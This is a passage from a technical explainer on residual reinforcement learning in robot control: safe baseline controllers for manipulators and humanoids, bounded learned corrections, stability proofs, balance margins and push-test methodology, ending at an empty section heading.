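# Safe baseline controllers with bounded learned corrections in manipulator and humanoid control

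## What a learned correction on a safe controller is

A robot arm that fits a peg into a hole can do most of the task with a conventional controller, a short formula that compares the gripper's position with its target and moves the gripper to close the gap. This works well in free air but less well in the last few millimetres, where the peg touches the rim, because friction and contact are hard to model and the formula usually leaves them out. One remedy is to keep the conventional controller unchanged and train a neural network to add a small correction to its command. Roboticists call this method residual reinforcement learning or residual policy learning, where the "residual" is the part of the task that the conventional controller leaves undone.

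The method began with single tabletop arms and has since moved to humanoid robots. *Gated Residual Body-Hand Coordination for Whole-Body Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) lists humanoid uses that include upper-body corrections to steady the robot's hands and corrections for handling a particular object, added to a general controller that makes the robot follow recorded motions. The method is appealing partly because a small correction takes less training than a whole controller, which experiments support well. It also seems safe, because a small addition to the commands of a conventional controller that already keeps the robot stable looks unlikely to do much harm, but it is harder to establish that the robot stays stable with the correction added.

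### Two commands added together

At each control step the robot carries out

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + a_{\text{res}}.$$

Here $a_{\text{base}}$ comes from the *baseline controller*, a fixed controller that its designers trust to keep the robot stable on its own. $a_{\text{res}}$ is the *residual correction*, which the network computes from the sensor readings and, in many designs, the baseline's command as well. Their sum $a$ is the *combined command*. Each is a list of numbers, one for each controlled joint or direction of motion. Suppose the baseline commands 2 mm of downward motion while the peg leans on the left rim of the hole. A trained network might add 0.3 mm to the right and a slight tilt, and the gripper makes both movements at once. Training changes only the network, so setting $a_{\text{res}}$ to zero restores the original controller.

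In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) used this sum on a UR5, a common industrial arm. Their baseline alone, a policy learned from 20 human demonstrations, inserted a peg in 36% of attempts in an easy version of the task and 28% in a hard one. They then trained the correction for 20 minutes on the easy version and 45 minutes on the hard one, with a person taking over the arm whenever it was about to fail. The success rates rose to 100% and 96%. They penalised the size of the corrections during training, which makes large corrections rarer but does not rule them out. A *bound* does rule them out, because it is a hard limit on the correction's size that the software enforces whatever the network outputs.

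### From position error to joint torque

A feedback controller measures the state of a system, compares it with a target and acts on the difference, over and over. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a room. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) the baseline was hardly more complicated than a thermostat:

$$\pi_H(s_t) = -k_p\,(x_t - x^*),$$

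where $x_t$ is the position of the gripper, $x^*$ is the goal and the *gain* $k_p$ sets how strongly the controller reacts to a given error. With gains of 1, 1 and 0.3 along the three axes, this rule centred the gripper over the goal and reached it in about ten steps from a start 5 cm above.

Something still has to turn such a command into motion. The motors in a robot's joints produce torque, a turning force that engineers measure in newton-metres (N·m). Holding a 1 kg weight at the end of a horizontal forearm half a metre long takes about 5 N·m at the elbow, ignoring the forearm's own weight. For a whole arm, the standard equation of motion is

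$$M(q)\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\dot q + g(q) = \tau + d,$$

in which $q$ is the list of joint angles, $M$ describes the arm's inertia, $C$ the forces that arise from its own motion, $g$ gravity, $\tau$ the motor torques and $d$ everything the model omits, such as an unexpected load. A baseline that works out $\tau$ from the left-hand side is accurate to the extent that $d$ is small or that it can estimate $d$. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*, gave a six-joint arm a baseline that does estimate $d$, and trained a residual torque to cancel the part that the estimate missed. On the real arm the tracking error fell by 27.8%.

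Many robots take a *joint position target* instead of a torque: "elbow to 90 degrees", say. A proportional-derivative (PD) law then computes the torque,

$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{des}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q,$$

which acts like a spring pulling the joint towards its target $q_{\text{des}}$ and a damper resisting its speed. If the elbow sags 2° below its target and $k_p$ is 50 N·m per radian, the spring term supplies about 1.7 N·m. A residual correction that raises the target by 1° adds roughly another 0.9 N·m. So a correction can reach the motors without ever being a torque itself. The residual controllers in *Elastra* (2026) work this way: the correction shifts the joint targets of a frozen controller, one of which raises a robot to its feet from lying down, and the PD law does the rest. The correction there has the form $\delta = s\tanh(a)$, with $a$ the network's raw output. Since the function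 tanh never leaves the range from −1 to 1, no correction can exceed $s$. That is a bound in its simplest form.

### What the learned part learns from

A *policy* is any rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does. Control engineers call this a feedback controller, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) notes. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The robot tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. For an insertion task, the reward might be the negative of the distance between part and goal, so it increases as the part gets closer.

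Reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics doesn't require anyone to model friction, but it learns which actions are bad largely by having the robot try some of them. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the finished policy is stable. In their overview of what each family of methods can guarantee while controlling a robot, Schoellig and colleagues list "none intrinsic" for this kind of reinforcement learning.

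### Two papers from December 2018

Two groups published the idea independently in the same month. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) worked with a real Sawyer arm that had to lower a block between two others standing loose on a table, without tipping them over. They divided the reward into $f(s_m) + g(s_o)$, where $s_m$ is the state of the robot and $s_o$ that of the objects. The $f$ part rewards bringing the gripper to the gap, a geometric problem that a hand-designed controller handles without training. The $g$ part rewards keeping the standing blocks upright, which they left to learning because it involves friction and contact. The command was therefore $u = \pi_H(s_m) + \pi_\theta(s_m, s_o)$, the same sum in different notation, where $\theta$ denotes the adjustable weights of the network.

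With the standing blocks straight, the hand-designed controller succeeded in 20 of 20 trials, both alone and with the learned correction. The researchers then set each block at random either straight or turned 20° in either direction. The hand-designed controller alone succeeded in only 2 of 20 trials, compared with 15 of 20 with the correction. In about three hours on the robot, the network had learned to nudge the turned blocks into place, which is very hard to program by hand. Twenty trials on one task is a small test, but a gap that large is unlikely to be luck. Learning without the baseline controller was slower and ended with worse performance.

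Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, stayed in simulation and tried six manipulation tasks. They wrote the sum as $\pi_\theta(s) = \pi(s) + f_\theta(s)$ and drew a useful consequence from it. Because the baseline $\pi$ does not depend on $\theta$,

$$\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s) = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(s),$$

so the training algorithm never has to differentiate the baseline. It can be a list of if-then rules, a planner or another network. They also set the last layer of the correction network to zero before training, which makes the combined command identical to the baseline's at the start.

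Their hardest task for the baseline required the arm to pick up a hook and drag a block with it, with noisy readings of both objects' positions. A hand-written controller succeeded about 15% of the time and learning from scratch made no progress, but the controller with a learned correction reached about 80%. In a pick-and-place task where the baseline's gains were deliberately set too high, making the gripper repeatedly overshoot, the combination reached a perfect score with about a tenth of the training that learning from scratch needed. The advantage was smaller in two simpler pushing tasks, where both methods reached a perfect score after roughly the same amount of training, but the combination performed much better during training.

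One of those pushing tasks is also an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or calibrated and those in which it runs. Silver and colleagues tuned a pushing rule on a cube with a friction coefficient of 1.0, where it was nearly perfect. When they lowered the coefficient to 0.18, the unchanged rule often shoved the cube off the table, and its success rate fell to about 45%. The correction fixed this, but only after training under the new friction. A robot handling a slippery part for the first time has not had that training.

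Both groups wanted easier learning and better performance, and they hoped for safety as well. Johannink and colleagues gave the risks of exploration as one of their motives, and they observed that the arm ranged more widely when it learned without a baseline. Their only remark about stability is that a properly designed baseline makes the robot's own errors die out exponentially if one ignores the learned controller, which is the part in doubt. Silver and colleagues wrote that the method "should never make a good initial policy worse", but starting the correction at zero guarantees this only at the very start of training. In their experiments, performance dropped early in training before it recovered, because the network that estimates future reward and guides the training was still poor.

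Ankile, Jiang and colleagues made much the same argument in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025). They trained corrections directly on a wheeled humanoid with two arms, five-fingered hands and 29 controlled joints. Success at picking up a small woolly ball rose from 14% to 64% after about 15 minutes of robot time. They describe the baseline as an "implicit safety constraint" because policies trained without one became faster but too aggressive for a real machine. This constraint is a tendency they observed in training. The robot also had wrist force limits and a self-collision check, neither of which depends on the baseline.

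### What a proof of stability has to show

A system is stable, in the strong sense used here, if it returns to its target after being displaced and does not stray far on the way. The usual tool for proving stability without predicting the system's path is a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like measure of error that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If this measure falls at every step, the system must end up at the target, much as a marble in a bowl loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom.

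For example, let $e_k$ be the position error of a gripper at step $k$, in millimetres, and suppose that the baseline controller halves it at each step: $e_{k+1} = 0.5\,e_k$. The Lyapunov function $V = e^2$ then falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step, so the error converges to zero.

Real robots also suffer disturbances, which complicates this. Add one to the example, $e_{k+1} = 0.5\,e_k + w_k$, and the error need never reach zero, but it obeys

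$$|e_k| \le 0.5^k\,|e_0| + 2\max_j |w_j|.$$

The starting error fades, and what remains is at most twice the largest disturbance. Starting 10 mm away with disturbances of up to 0.1 mm, the gripper is within about 0.21 mm of its target after ten steps. *Input-to-state stability* (ISS) is the general form of this property: the error stays below the sum of a term that depends on the starting error and fades with time, and a term that depends on the largest disturbance and grows with it. In symbols, with $x_k$ the error at step $k$,

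$$\|x_k\| \le \beta(\|x_0\|, k) + \gamma\big(\max_{j<k}\|w_j\|\big).$$

With ISS, we can treat a learned correction as part of the disturbance $w$. The stability guarantee then holds whatever the network has learned, as long as its output stays under a known limit. In the example, a correction bounded at 0.1 mm can hold the gripper at most 0.2 mm off target in the long run, even if the network pushes the wrong way at every step. Kim and colleagues base their guarantee for the six-joint arm on this kind of argument.

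Stability in this sense is only part of safety. Schoellig and colleagues distinguish stability, which concerns where a system ends up, from safety, which concerns whether it respects its limits at every moment on the way. For example, an arm can settle on its target after sweeping through the space where someone's hand was.

### Is the sum safe?

On a real robot, whether a safe baseline plus a small correction is still safe depends on the baseline's margin, what the bound limits, and whether conditions stay as the designers assumed. In the one-line example, the gripper's error stays small, which takes a few lines of algebra to prove.

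The *stability margin* is the largest disturbance from which the baseline can still bring the robot back. A correction is "small" if it is small compared with this margin. A humanoid usually has a smaller margin than an arm bolted to a bench because it can fall over.

Limiting the size of a correction does not limit how fast it changes or in which direction it acts. *Predict the Swing, Match the Speed* (2026), which describes a robot guiding hanging drill pipe into place, warns that unsmoothed actions from a learned policy excite the hardware. This problem depends more on how fast commands change than on how large they are. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) treats how much authority the correction gets, and in which directions, as the central problem once the baseline is frozen. Designers therefore often add a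 *gate*, a rule that decides when, in which direction and how strongly the correction may act. Some also add a *safety filter*, a last step that changes the combined command as little as possible to meet a stability or safety condition.

Finally, every proof or test covers an *operating region*, the set of states and physical conditions for which someone has proved, assumed or tested the baseline's stability. Kim and colleagues assume that a suitable region exists, because constructing one explicitly for a six-joint arm is intractable, and their guarantee holds only if the arm stays inside it. A heavier load or a slippery floor can take a robot out of such a region with no change in its software. The robot then needs a *fallback*, a behaviour to switch to when the correction, or the whole controller, can no longer be trusted.

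## Choosing a baseline controller and measuring its stability margin

In the gripper example, a correction of 0.1 mm did little harm because the baseline halved the error at every step. With a baseline that lets errors grow, the same 0.1 mm could start an error that is never corrected. But researchers use the word "residual" for corrections to baselines as different as a control law with a stability proof, an optimiser that replans the motion many times a second, a frozen neural network, and a recording of a moving person. A small correction preserves safety only if the baseline is already safe, and a recording provides no safety on its own.

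### Control laws with a stability proof

Robot arms have the best-supported baselines. For a rigid arm bolted to a bench, there are control laws whose stability follows from a few lines of algebra. *Impedance control* is a common choice when the arm has to touch things. In its simplest form it is the PD law, with its springs and dampers, plus a term $g(q)$ that cancels gravity:

$$\tau = g(q) - K(q - q^*) - D\dot q,$$

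where $K$ is the stiffness of the springs, $D$ the strength of the dampers and $q^*$ the target. The Lyapunov function is the energy of motion plus the energy in the springs:

$$V = \tfrac12 \dot q^\top M \dot q + \tfrac12 (q-q^*)^\top K (q-q^*), \qquad \dot V = -\dot q^\top D \dot q.$$

The dampers can only remove energy, and the springs let the arm rest only at the target, so the arm settles there. Control engineers call such a system *passive*, meaning it never gives out more energy than it has stored or received. A passive arm also stays stable when it presses against another passive object, such as a table, so this method suits contact work.

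A residual torque adds one term to the energy rate, giving $\dot V = -\dot q^\top D\dot q + \dot q^\top \tau_{\text{res}}$, so the correction adds energy to the arm whenever it pushes in the direction of motion. For a single joint with a damper of 2 N·m per radian per second and a correction bounded at 1 N·m, the damper removes energy faster than the correction can add it whenever the joint moves faster than 0.5 radians per second. If the spring has a stiffness of 50 N·m per radian, a constant correction of 1 N·m holds the joint about 1.1° off target. The arm is no longer strictly passive, but the correction's effect has a limit that can be calculated.

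The impedance law above needs to know gravity's pull on the arm, and an arm that picks up unknown objects does not know it exactly. In 1987 Jean-Jacques Slotine and Weiping Li published an adaptive law that estimates the masses while the arm moves. It combines the position and velocity errors in one quantity, $s = (\dot q - \dot q_d) + \Lambda(q - q_d)$, where $q_d$ is the desired motion and $\Lambda$ sets the balance between the two errors. The torque and the rule for updating the estimates are

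$$\tau = Y\hat a - K_D s, \qquad \dot{\hat a} = -\Gamma Y^\top s.$$

Here $\hat a$ contains the estimated physical parameters, $Y$ is a known matrix that converts them into the torque for the motion, $K_D$ is a damping gain and $\Gamma$ sets how fast the estimates change. With $V = \tfrac12 s^\top M s + \tfrac12 \tilde a^\top \Gamma^{-1}\tilde a$, where $\tilde a$ is the error in the estimates, the unknown terms cancel and $\dot V = -s^\top K_D s$. The tracking error therefore goes to zero even if the estimates never reach their true values.

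Under this law, a persistent learned correction causes a lasting tracking error, and the update rule changes the estimates as if wrong masses had caused the error. $\dot V$ has no term that pulls the estimates back, so they can drift. The usual remedies are to stop adapting when the error is small or to let the estimates decay slowly towards a nominal value.

Both proofs assume rigid links, a fixed base, and a motor at every joint that instantly delivers any commanded torque. Real arms come close enough to these assumptions for the proofs to be useful, but the guarantees can fail if a gearbox is flexible or there is a delay.

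### Model predictive control

At each control step, *model predictive control* (MPC) uses a model of the robot to plan a short stretch of motion that minimises an objective, subject to limits such as friction and joint range. The robot carries out only the start of the plan before the solver plans again from the newly measured state. The usual proof that this loop is stable takes the best plan's objective value as the Lyapunov function. It requires an accurate model, a good enough solution at every step and an extra condition on the end of the plan, often that it finishes in a region where a simpler controller provably works. Even then the guarantee is local, covering only the states from which a suitable plan exists.

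*Residual MPC* (Jeon, Lee et al., 2025) adds a learned correction to an MPC for the MIT Humanoid, a robot of about 25 kg with ten motorised leg joints. The MPC plans 12 steps ahead. It models how contact forces move the trunk, but it has no torque limits for individual joints, no constraint against the legs colliding and no special condition on the end of the plan. To run 100 times a second, the solver works on one simplified version of the problem per cycle and stops after 25 iterations. These are sensible engineering choices, but they leave the controller without a stability proof.

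The combined command is

$$\tau = \tau_{\text{MPC}} + 0.1\,\tau_{\text{res}},$$

with the correction acting on the legs only. The factor 0.1 makes the correction smaller without setting a hard limit on it. The network feeds a PD law of its own, centred on a fixed default pose, because the researchers wanted the learned part to stay reasonable if the MPC's solution diverged. A designer with complete trust in the baseline would not need that precaution.

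In simulation, the baseline MPC failed in three situations. On uneven ground, the robot fell soon after starting because the controller's plan assumed a flat floor and the feet touched down at the wrong moments. When Jeon and colleagues changed the gait to include moments with both feet on the ground or both in the air, the robot could not walk stably. When it turned at 2.5 radians per second, its knees collided. With the learned correction, the robot handled all three, although training had covered only flat ground and one gait. The range of forward speeds it could follow also grew by roughly 78%.

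This is a good result for performance, but it weakens the case that the baseline keeps the robot safe. On rough ground the correction keeps the robot upright, so switching it off would restore a controller that falls. Jeon and colleagues also compared the directions of the two torques over a step. The correction generally opposed the MPC torque, and shortly before a foot touched down it pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction. They tested the real robot walking forwards, walking sideways and turning, and kept the tests mild to protect the hardware.

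### Frozen learned policies

A neural network can also serve as the baseline if its designers freeze its weights and train a correction on top. The only evidence that such a baseline is stable is how it has behaved so far. In *OmniXtreme*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used one for flips, breakdancing and martial arts on the Unitree G1, a 35 kg humanoid about 1.3 m tall. They trained a separate policy for each motion, then trained one large network to imitate all of these policies and froze it. A smaller network then learned a correction to the large network's output.

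In simulation, the frozen network alone completed 95.16% of clips from the most acrobatic set of motions. The correction raised this to 95.64%, which suggests that the baseline hardly needed help there. On the real robot, however, the frozen network was unreliable at flips and breakdancing and consistently failed at the acrobatic routines. Wang and colleagues had trained the correction with realistic motor limits, more varied simulated conditions and a penalty on heavy braking. With it, the robot completed 91% of 157 trials across 24 motions without manual intervention or a safety stop.

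A difference of half a percentage point in simulation corresponded to the difference between failure and success on hardware. Success in simulation is evidence about a learned baseline only for the physics the simulator includes. Real motors lose torque at high speed, and the baseline's training left this out.

Training a controller with a stability condition does not guarantee that it will be stable. In *HULK*, Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 controller to carry heavy loads and penalised it for approaching a balance limit. The trained network runs without that check, and they state that it has no safety guarantee at run time.

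### Reference motions

A reference motion is a list of joint angles over time. It usually comes from recording a person and converting the recording to the robot's proportions, a step called retargeting. A PD law can hold each joint near its listed angle, but the listed angles don't change when the robot starts to tip, so the robot can fall over even while every joint follows them closely.

In *I-CTRL*, Yan, Valls Mascaro and colleagues (2024) trained corrections to 8,855 retargeted motions on five simulated humanoids. Their retargeting method ignores dynamics, so in some recordings a foot passes through the floor or stays just above it. Each joint target is the recorded angle plus a correction of at most 10° in the arms and 30° in the legs and torso. The robots followed 82.94% of the motions on average, ranging from 74.48% for the heaviest robot to 94.08% for the G1.

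These limits are hard bounds, but they were not chosen for safety. Yan and colleagues kept the arms close to the recording to preserve its style, and gave the legs more room so that the policy could find physically possible motions. The bound is therefore loosest for the legs, which keep the robot balanced. A 30° correction at the hip is large, since it moves the foot of a 60 cm leg by about 31 cm.

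They also tested a worse baseline by adding random errors to a walking recording for BRUCE, a robot 70 cm tall. The robot never fell with the original recording. When the errors had a standard deviation of 10°, it fell in 13.5% of trials, and its path-following rate dropped from 91.1% to 60.6%. The recording could not correct the policy's mistakes, although the policy could make up for some of the errors added to the recording.

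*RobotDancing* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used the same sum for dances of about three minutes, with jumps, spins and cartwheels. The researchers corrected only the joints that swing the hips and knees forwards and backwards, and passed the recorded angles straight to the others. This gave a mean body-position error of 89 mm, compared with 101 mm when they corrected every joint. All eight dances worked in simulation. Five also worked on a real G1, but the researchers couldn't try the other three because of maintenance on the robot.

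Their comparison policy without residuals had an error of 109 mm, but it computed complete joint targets and so did its own balancing. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues report what happens when a robot follows the recording alone. This is not a fault in their work, because they don't present the recording as a safe baseline. But the safety argument does not apply to a controller just because it uses residuals as these systems do. A designer who wants both the recorded motion and the safety argument can feed the recording to a controller that already balances the robot, and use that controller as the baseline.

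### Why a humanoid has less to spare than an arm

Jeon and colleagues write the equation of motion of a humanoid as

$$M(q)\ddot q + h(q,\dot q) = J(q)^\top F + S^\top \tau.$$

The term $h$ collects gravity and the forces from the robot's own motion. Unlike the arm's equation, this one includes the trunk's position and orientation in the coordinates $q$. No motor drives those six coordinates directly, so the matrix $S$ leaves them out. Only gravity and the contact forces $F$ can change the robot's overall momentum, and the floor can push on a foot but cannot pull it down. The proofs for arms assume that a motor drives every coordinate, so they do not apply here.

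A simple model shows how much this matters. The *linear inverted pendulum* puts the robot's whole mass at one point, at a constant height $z$ on a massless leg. Let $c$ be the horizontal position of that mass and $p$ the *centre of pressure*, the point under the foot where the floor's upward push effectively acts. By changing the torque at the ankle, the robot can move $p$ within the sole. The mass accelerates away from $p$:

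$$\ddot c = \omega^2 (c - p), \qquad \omega = \sqrt{g/z}.$$

With the centre of mass at 0.9 m, $\omega = \sqrt{9.81/0.9}$, or about 3.3 per second.

Position alone does not determine whether the robot can stop, because a mass that is still centred may already be moving fast. The *capture point* combines position and speed:

$$\xi = c + \dot c/\omega.$$

If the centre of pressure sits exactly at $\xi$, the mass comes to rest above it. Dang and colleagues derive how the capture point moves by differentiating this and substituting the pendulum equation:

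$$\dot\xi = \dot c + \frac{\ddot c}{\omega} = \dot c + \omega(c-p) = \omega(\xi - p).$$

The gap between $\xi$ and $p$ therefore grows at a rate proportional to its size. If $p$ stays fixed, the gap doubles every $\ln 2/3.3 \approx 0.21$ seconds. A constant push on the impedance-controlled joint produced a constant offset of 1.1°, whereas an error that a humanoid's feet do not correct keeps growing until the robot steps or falls.

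Suppose the foot lets the centre of pressure move up to 10 cm forward from its resting place, and a shove puts the capture point at 9 cm. The baseline moves the centre of pressure to 10 cm, so $\dot\xi = 3.3 \times (9-10) = -3.3$ cm per second. The capture point moves back slowly at first, then faster, and reaches zero after about 0.7 seconds. If the shove had put the capture point beyond 10 cm, the centre of pressure could not have moved far enough forward to bring it back.

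If a learned correction can shift the centre of pressure by 2 cm and pushes the wrong way, the centre of pressure reaches only 8 cm. From the same 9 cm, the capture point starts moving away at 3.3 cm per second and is 18 cm out after 0.7 seconds. The largest error from which the robot can recover without a step shrinks from 10 cm to 8 cm.

*Emergence of Human-comparable Balancing Behaviors by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a formula for the largest impulse (force multiplied by time) that the robot can absorb from rest: $J = m\omega\Delta$, where $m$ is the mass and $\Delta$ is the distance the center of pressure can move. For a 50 kg robot, this impulse falls from 16.5 to 13.2 N·s. If the push lasts a tenth of a second, the largest force the robot can withstand falls from 165 N to 132 N.

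Steady forces use up part of the same 10 cm. The capture-point equation in *Push Recovery of a Humanoid Robot Based on Model Predictive Control* (2016) has a term $F/(m\omega)$ for an outside force $F$, which has the same effect as moving the centre of pressure by $Fz/(mg)$. A steady 20 N pull on the 50 kg robot uses about 3.7 cm. After subtracting the hostile correction as well, 4.3 cm remain.

The model leaves out a good deal:

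- The mass stays at one height, and the robot cannot swing its arms or bend at the hips to regain balance.
- The foot stays flat and does not slip, and the pressure moves instantly.
- The controller knows the position and speed of the mass exactly.
- The baseline cannot reach further to make up for the correction.
- The robot does not take a step.

Swinging the arms and stepping would help a real robot keep its balance, while delay, slip and sensor error would make balancing harder. Stepping has the largest effect. In push tests by Dang and colleagues, the capture point under their best controller went on average 16 cm beyond the area under and between the feet, yet the robot withstood pushes of up to 130 N from every direction tested. The 10 cm margin therefore applies to a robot standing still, and the margin of a robot that can step has to be measured in tests.

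### Measuring the margin

The tests should begin with the learned correction switched off, because a result for the combined system does not show what the baseline can do alone. The most common test is to push the robot with increasing force until it falls. Published push tests vary so much that their results are hard to compare, but their differences are a good guide to what a test should record.

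The duration of a push matters as much as its force, so a stability margin given only as a force is nearly meaningless. *RecoverFormer* (2026) applied pushes of 50 to 300 N to a simulated G1 for 0.1 seconds. Dang and colleagues pushed the same model of robot for a full second, so their 130 N push delivered more than four times the impulse of a 300 N push in *RecoverFormer*.

The direction and timing of a push can change the measured limit by a factor of two. *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports that an MPC-driven humanoid walking at 0.1 m/s withstood pushes of up to 245 N from behind, 175 N from left to right and only 80 N from right to left. The two sides differed because of which foot was on the ground, as a push towards the supporting leg is easier to absorb than one away from it. To capture this, *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous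 Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) tests 12 directions at each of four moments in a step.

The worst margin, 80 N in this case, is the one that matters for safety, and an average can hide it. *ADP* (2026) defines the margin as the largest impulse at which the robot's recovery rate, averaged over four directions, is at least 80%, and reports 115.5 N·s. This allows a fair comparison between controllers, but a robot could meet this threshold while recovering in only 20% of trials in one direction, even at low force, if it always recovered in the other three.

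The height of a push also matters. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), the robot recovered most often from low pushes and least often from high ones. The researchers repeated their tests in a second simulator with a stricter contact model, which is an easy way to check whether a margin depends on one simulator's physics.

The tester also has to define recovery before starting. *RecoverFormer* requires the robot to stay within 45° of vertical and to stand stably again within 10 seconds. *LocoWM* (2026), which tests a learned correction for walking with a load, measures whether the robot keeps its payload, so a robot that stays up but drops its load would fail even if it met *RecoverFormer*'s criteria. By *LocoWM*'s measure, its robot tolerated sideways pushes better than pushes from the front or back.

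A binary search finds the limit quickly by repeatedly halving the range between a push that the robot survives and one that it does not, as in *Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* (2026). This works if a stronger push is always harder to survive, which may not be true for a walking robot because a stronger push may trigger a well-placed step. It is safer to repeat the test at several strengths below the apparent limit.

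A recovery rate measured from few trials is uncertain. *RecoverFormer* reports 100% recovery at forces up to 100 N, with 200 trials per force. Even with no falls in 200 independent trials, the true fall rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. Splitting the trials by push direction increases the uncertainty because each direction has fewer trials. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports more than 300 pushes on the small biped Bolt, but still attributes an oddly strong result in one direction to too little data.

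On hardware, the impulse of each push needs to be measured, which a force sensor at the point of contact can do. The tests in *Booster Lab* (2026) used a 10 kg ball released from 1.3 m, with an estimated impulse of up to about 50 N·s. That is the ball's full momentum after falling that far, so the estimate holds only if the ball stops dead against the robot. The impulse is smaller if the ball glances off and larger if it bounces back.

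The next test is a load sweep, which should vary the load's position as well as its weight. Dang and colleagues increased the load on a real G1 until the robot could no longer finish the task. It carried up to 12.25 kg on its wrists, but only 7 kg when holding a small fridge against its chest and 6.1 kg when holding a canister at its side. A single payload rating would have been wrong for at least two of these tasks.

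The pendulum model gives a first estimate of how much friction the robot needs. Moving the centre of pressure 10 cm ahead of the mass requires a sideways force of $0.10/0.9$ times the robot's weight, so the foot slips if the coefficient of friction is below about 0.11. Few floors are that slippery, but stepping and landing need more grip than standing. Wang and colleagues trained with sliding friction between 0.3 and 1.2. That range describes only the training conditions, so a friction sweep is still needed to find where the robot falls. Testing pushes and loads on the slippery floor also matters, because each reduces the same margin.

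A *saturation check* identifies moments when the baseline already uses all the torque the motors can produce. A motor's torque limit depends on its speed. In the model by Wang and colleagues, the G1's knee motor can apply up to 111 N·m at the joint at speeds up to 14.5 rad/s, and this limit then falls linearly to zero at 22.7 rad/s. Halfway between those speeds, about 55 N·m is available. If a fast recovery step needs 80 N·m there, the motor cannot supply it, with or without a learned correction. The check therefore has to compare the torque logged during the hardest pushes with the motor's limit at the speed logged at the same moment.

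A controller can also reach electrical limits or run out of computing time. In one stage of the tests by Wang and colleagues, the acrobatic routines failed mainly because of power protection, such as a shutdown from excess current during a hard landing. For an MPC, solver time is the scarce resource. Jeon and colleagues started simulated robots at random speeds of up to 0.5 m/s and counted how many were still upright after five seconds, using different numbers of solver iterations. Beyond a certain number, more iterations brought almost no benefit.

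The procedure ends with a written record of where the baseline fails on its own. Each entry should give the push, load, floor, speed and gait phase, and say whether the cause was lost balance, a saturated motor, a protective shutdown or a solver that found no plan. The passing tests outline the baseline's operating region, and the same logs can supply the constants for an ISS bound. The failures matter most in conditions where the robot later succeeds with the correction, as on the rough ground in *Residual MPC*. The robot needs another way to stop in those conditions, because setting the correction to zero would leave it with a baseline that fails there.

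## Choosing where the correction enters the control loop

In a humanoid, a planner picks the next foothold or the motion to follow, a balance controller turns this plan into joint position targets, and a PD law turns the targets into motor torques. Designers can add the learned correction at any of these stages. If the robot works in contact with people or objects, they can also use it to shift the rest position of a virtual spring. The entry point determines the unit of the bound, such as newton-metres for a torque correction or centimetres for a footstep correction. Converting one bound into the other requires knowing how every later stage behaves.

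| Entry point | What the bound limits | What it leaves unlimited | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | Torque added at each joint (N·m) | Joint movement, and the force at the hand or foot, which varies with posture | Six-joint arm, MIT Humanoid, simulated leg-rehabilitation robot |
| Joint position target | Shift of each target angle (degrees) | Torque, which grows with the PD gain, and the joint's actual angle | Unitree G1 |
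| Reference motion | Change in the motion the balance controller follows | The balance controller's response to that change | Unitree G1 |
| Footstep location | Shift and rotation of the next foothold (cm, degrees) | The foothold's final position on the ground, and its effect on balance | Unitree G1 |
| Rest position of a virtual spring | Shift of the rest position (cm) | Impact forces, and steady forces too if the robot only imitates a spring | Franka FR3 arm, 70 kg humanoid |

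The fewer stages there are between the correction and the motors, the easier it is to calculate what a bound allows. But a correction that enters early passes through the balance controller, which can still adjust its response to keep the robot upright. It can also react to a small change in its input with a large, unwanted movement.

### Joint torque

The torque command is the closest point to the motors where a correction can enter the loop. Kim and colleagues added the correction there on their six-joint arm, where it cancels a disturbance torque. A bound of 1 N·m limits how much the network can add to each joint's command.

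The resulting force at the hand depends on posture. Consider an arm with two links of length $l = 0.3$ m, pushing along the line from shoulder to hand. An elbow torque $\tau$ produces a force

$$F = \frac{\tau}{l\,\sin(\theta/2)},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle by which the elbow bends away from straight. At 90°, a torque of 1 N·m produces 4.7 N, but at 10° it produces 38 N. The same geometry applies to the knee of a humanoid that stands with nearly straight legs.

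A torque bound also doesn't guarantee that the correction stays smaller than the baseline's torque. The baseline's torque passes through zero whenever it changes direction, and at that moment even a tiny correction exceeds it. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Residual DDPG-Augmented Computed Torque Control* (2026) makes this point about a cable-driven leg rehabilitation robot with a separate limit on the correction at each joint. The paper therefore compares the sizes of the two torques in simulation instead of relying on the limits.

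Torque may also be harder to learn with. Jeon and colleagues tried three ways of correcting the MPC that drives the MIT Humanoid. In the first, the network shifted the MPC's joint targets. In the second, it set the targets of a separate PD law, whose torque they added to the MPC's. In the third, it produced torques directly. The third version earned much lower rewards than the other two, which did about equally well. They attribute this to torque controlling acceleration, which makes it difficult to explore smooth movements by trial and error. But the torque outputs were also numerically larger, so the same penalties on large and fast-changing outputs may have held back the third version more.

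They chose the second version, which makes the correction harder to switch off. Even when the network outputs zero, the separate PD law pulls every joint towards its default pose. With a gain of 50 N·m per radian and a joint 0.5 radians from its default angle, the pull is 25 N·m, which scaling reduces to 2.5 N·m. To restore the original MPC, the software has to set the scaling factor to zero.

### Joint position targets

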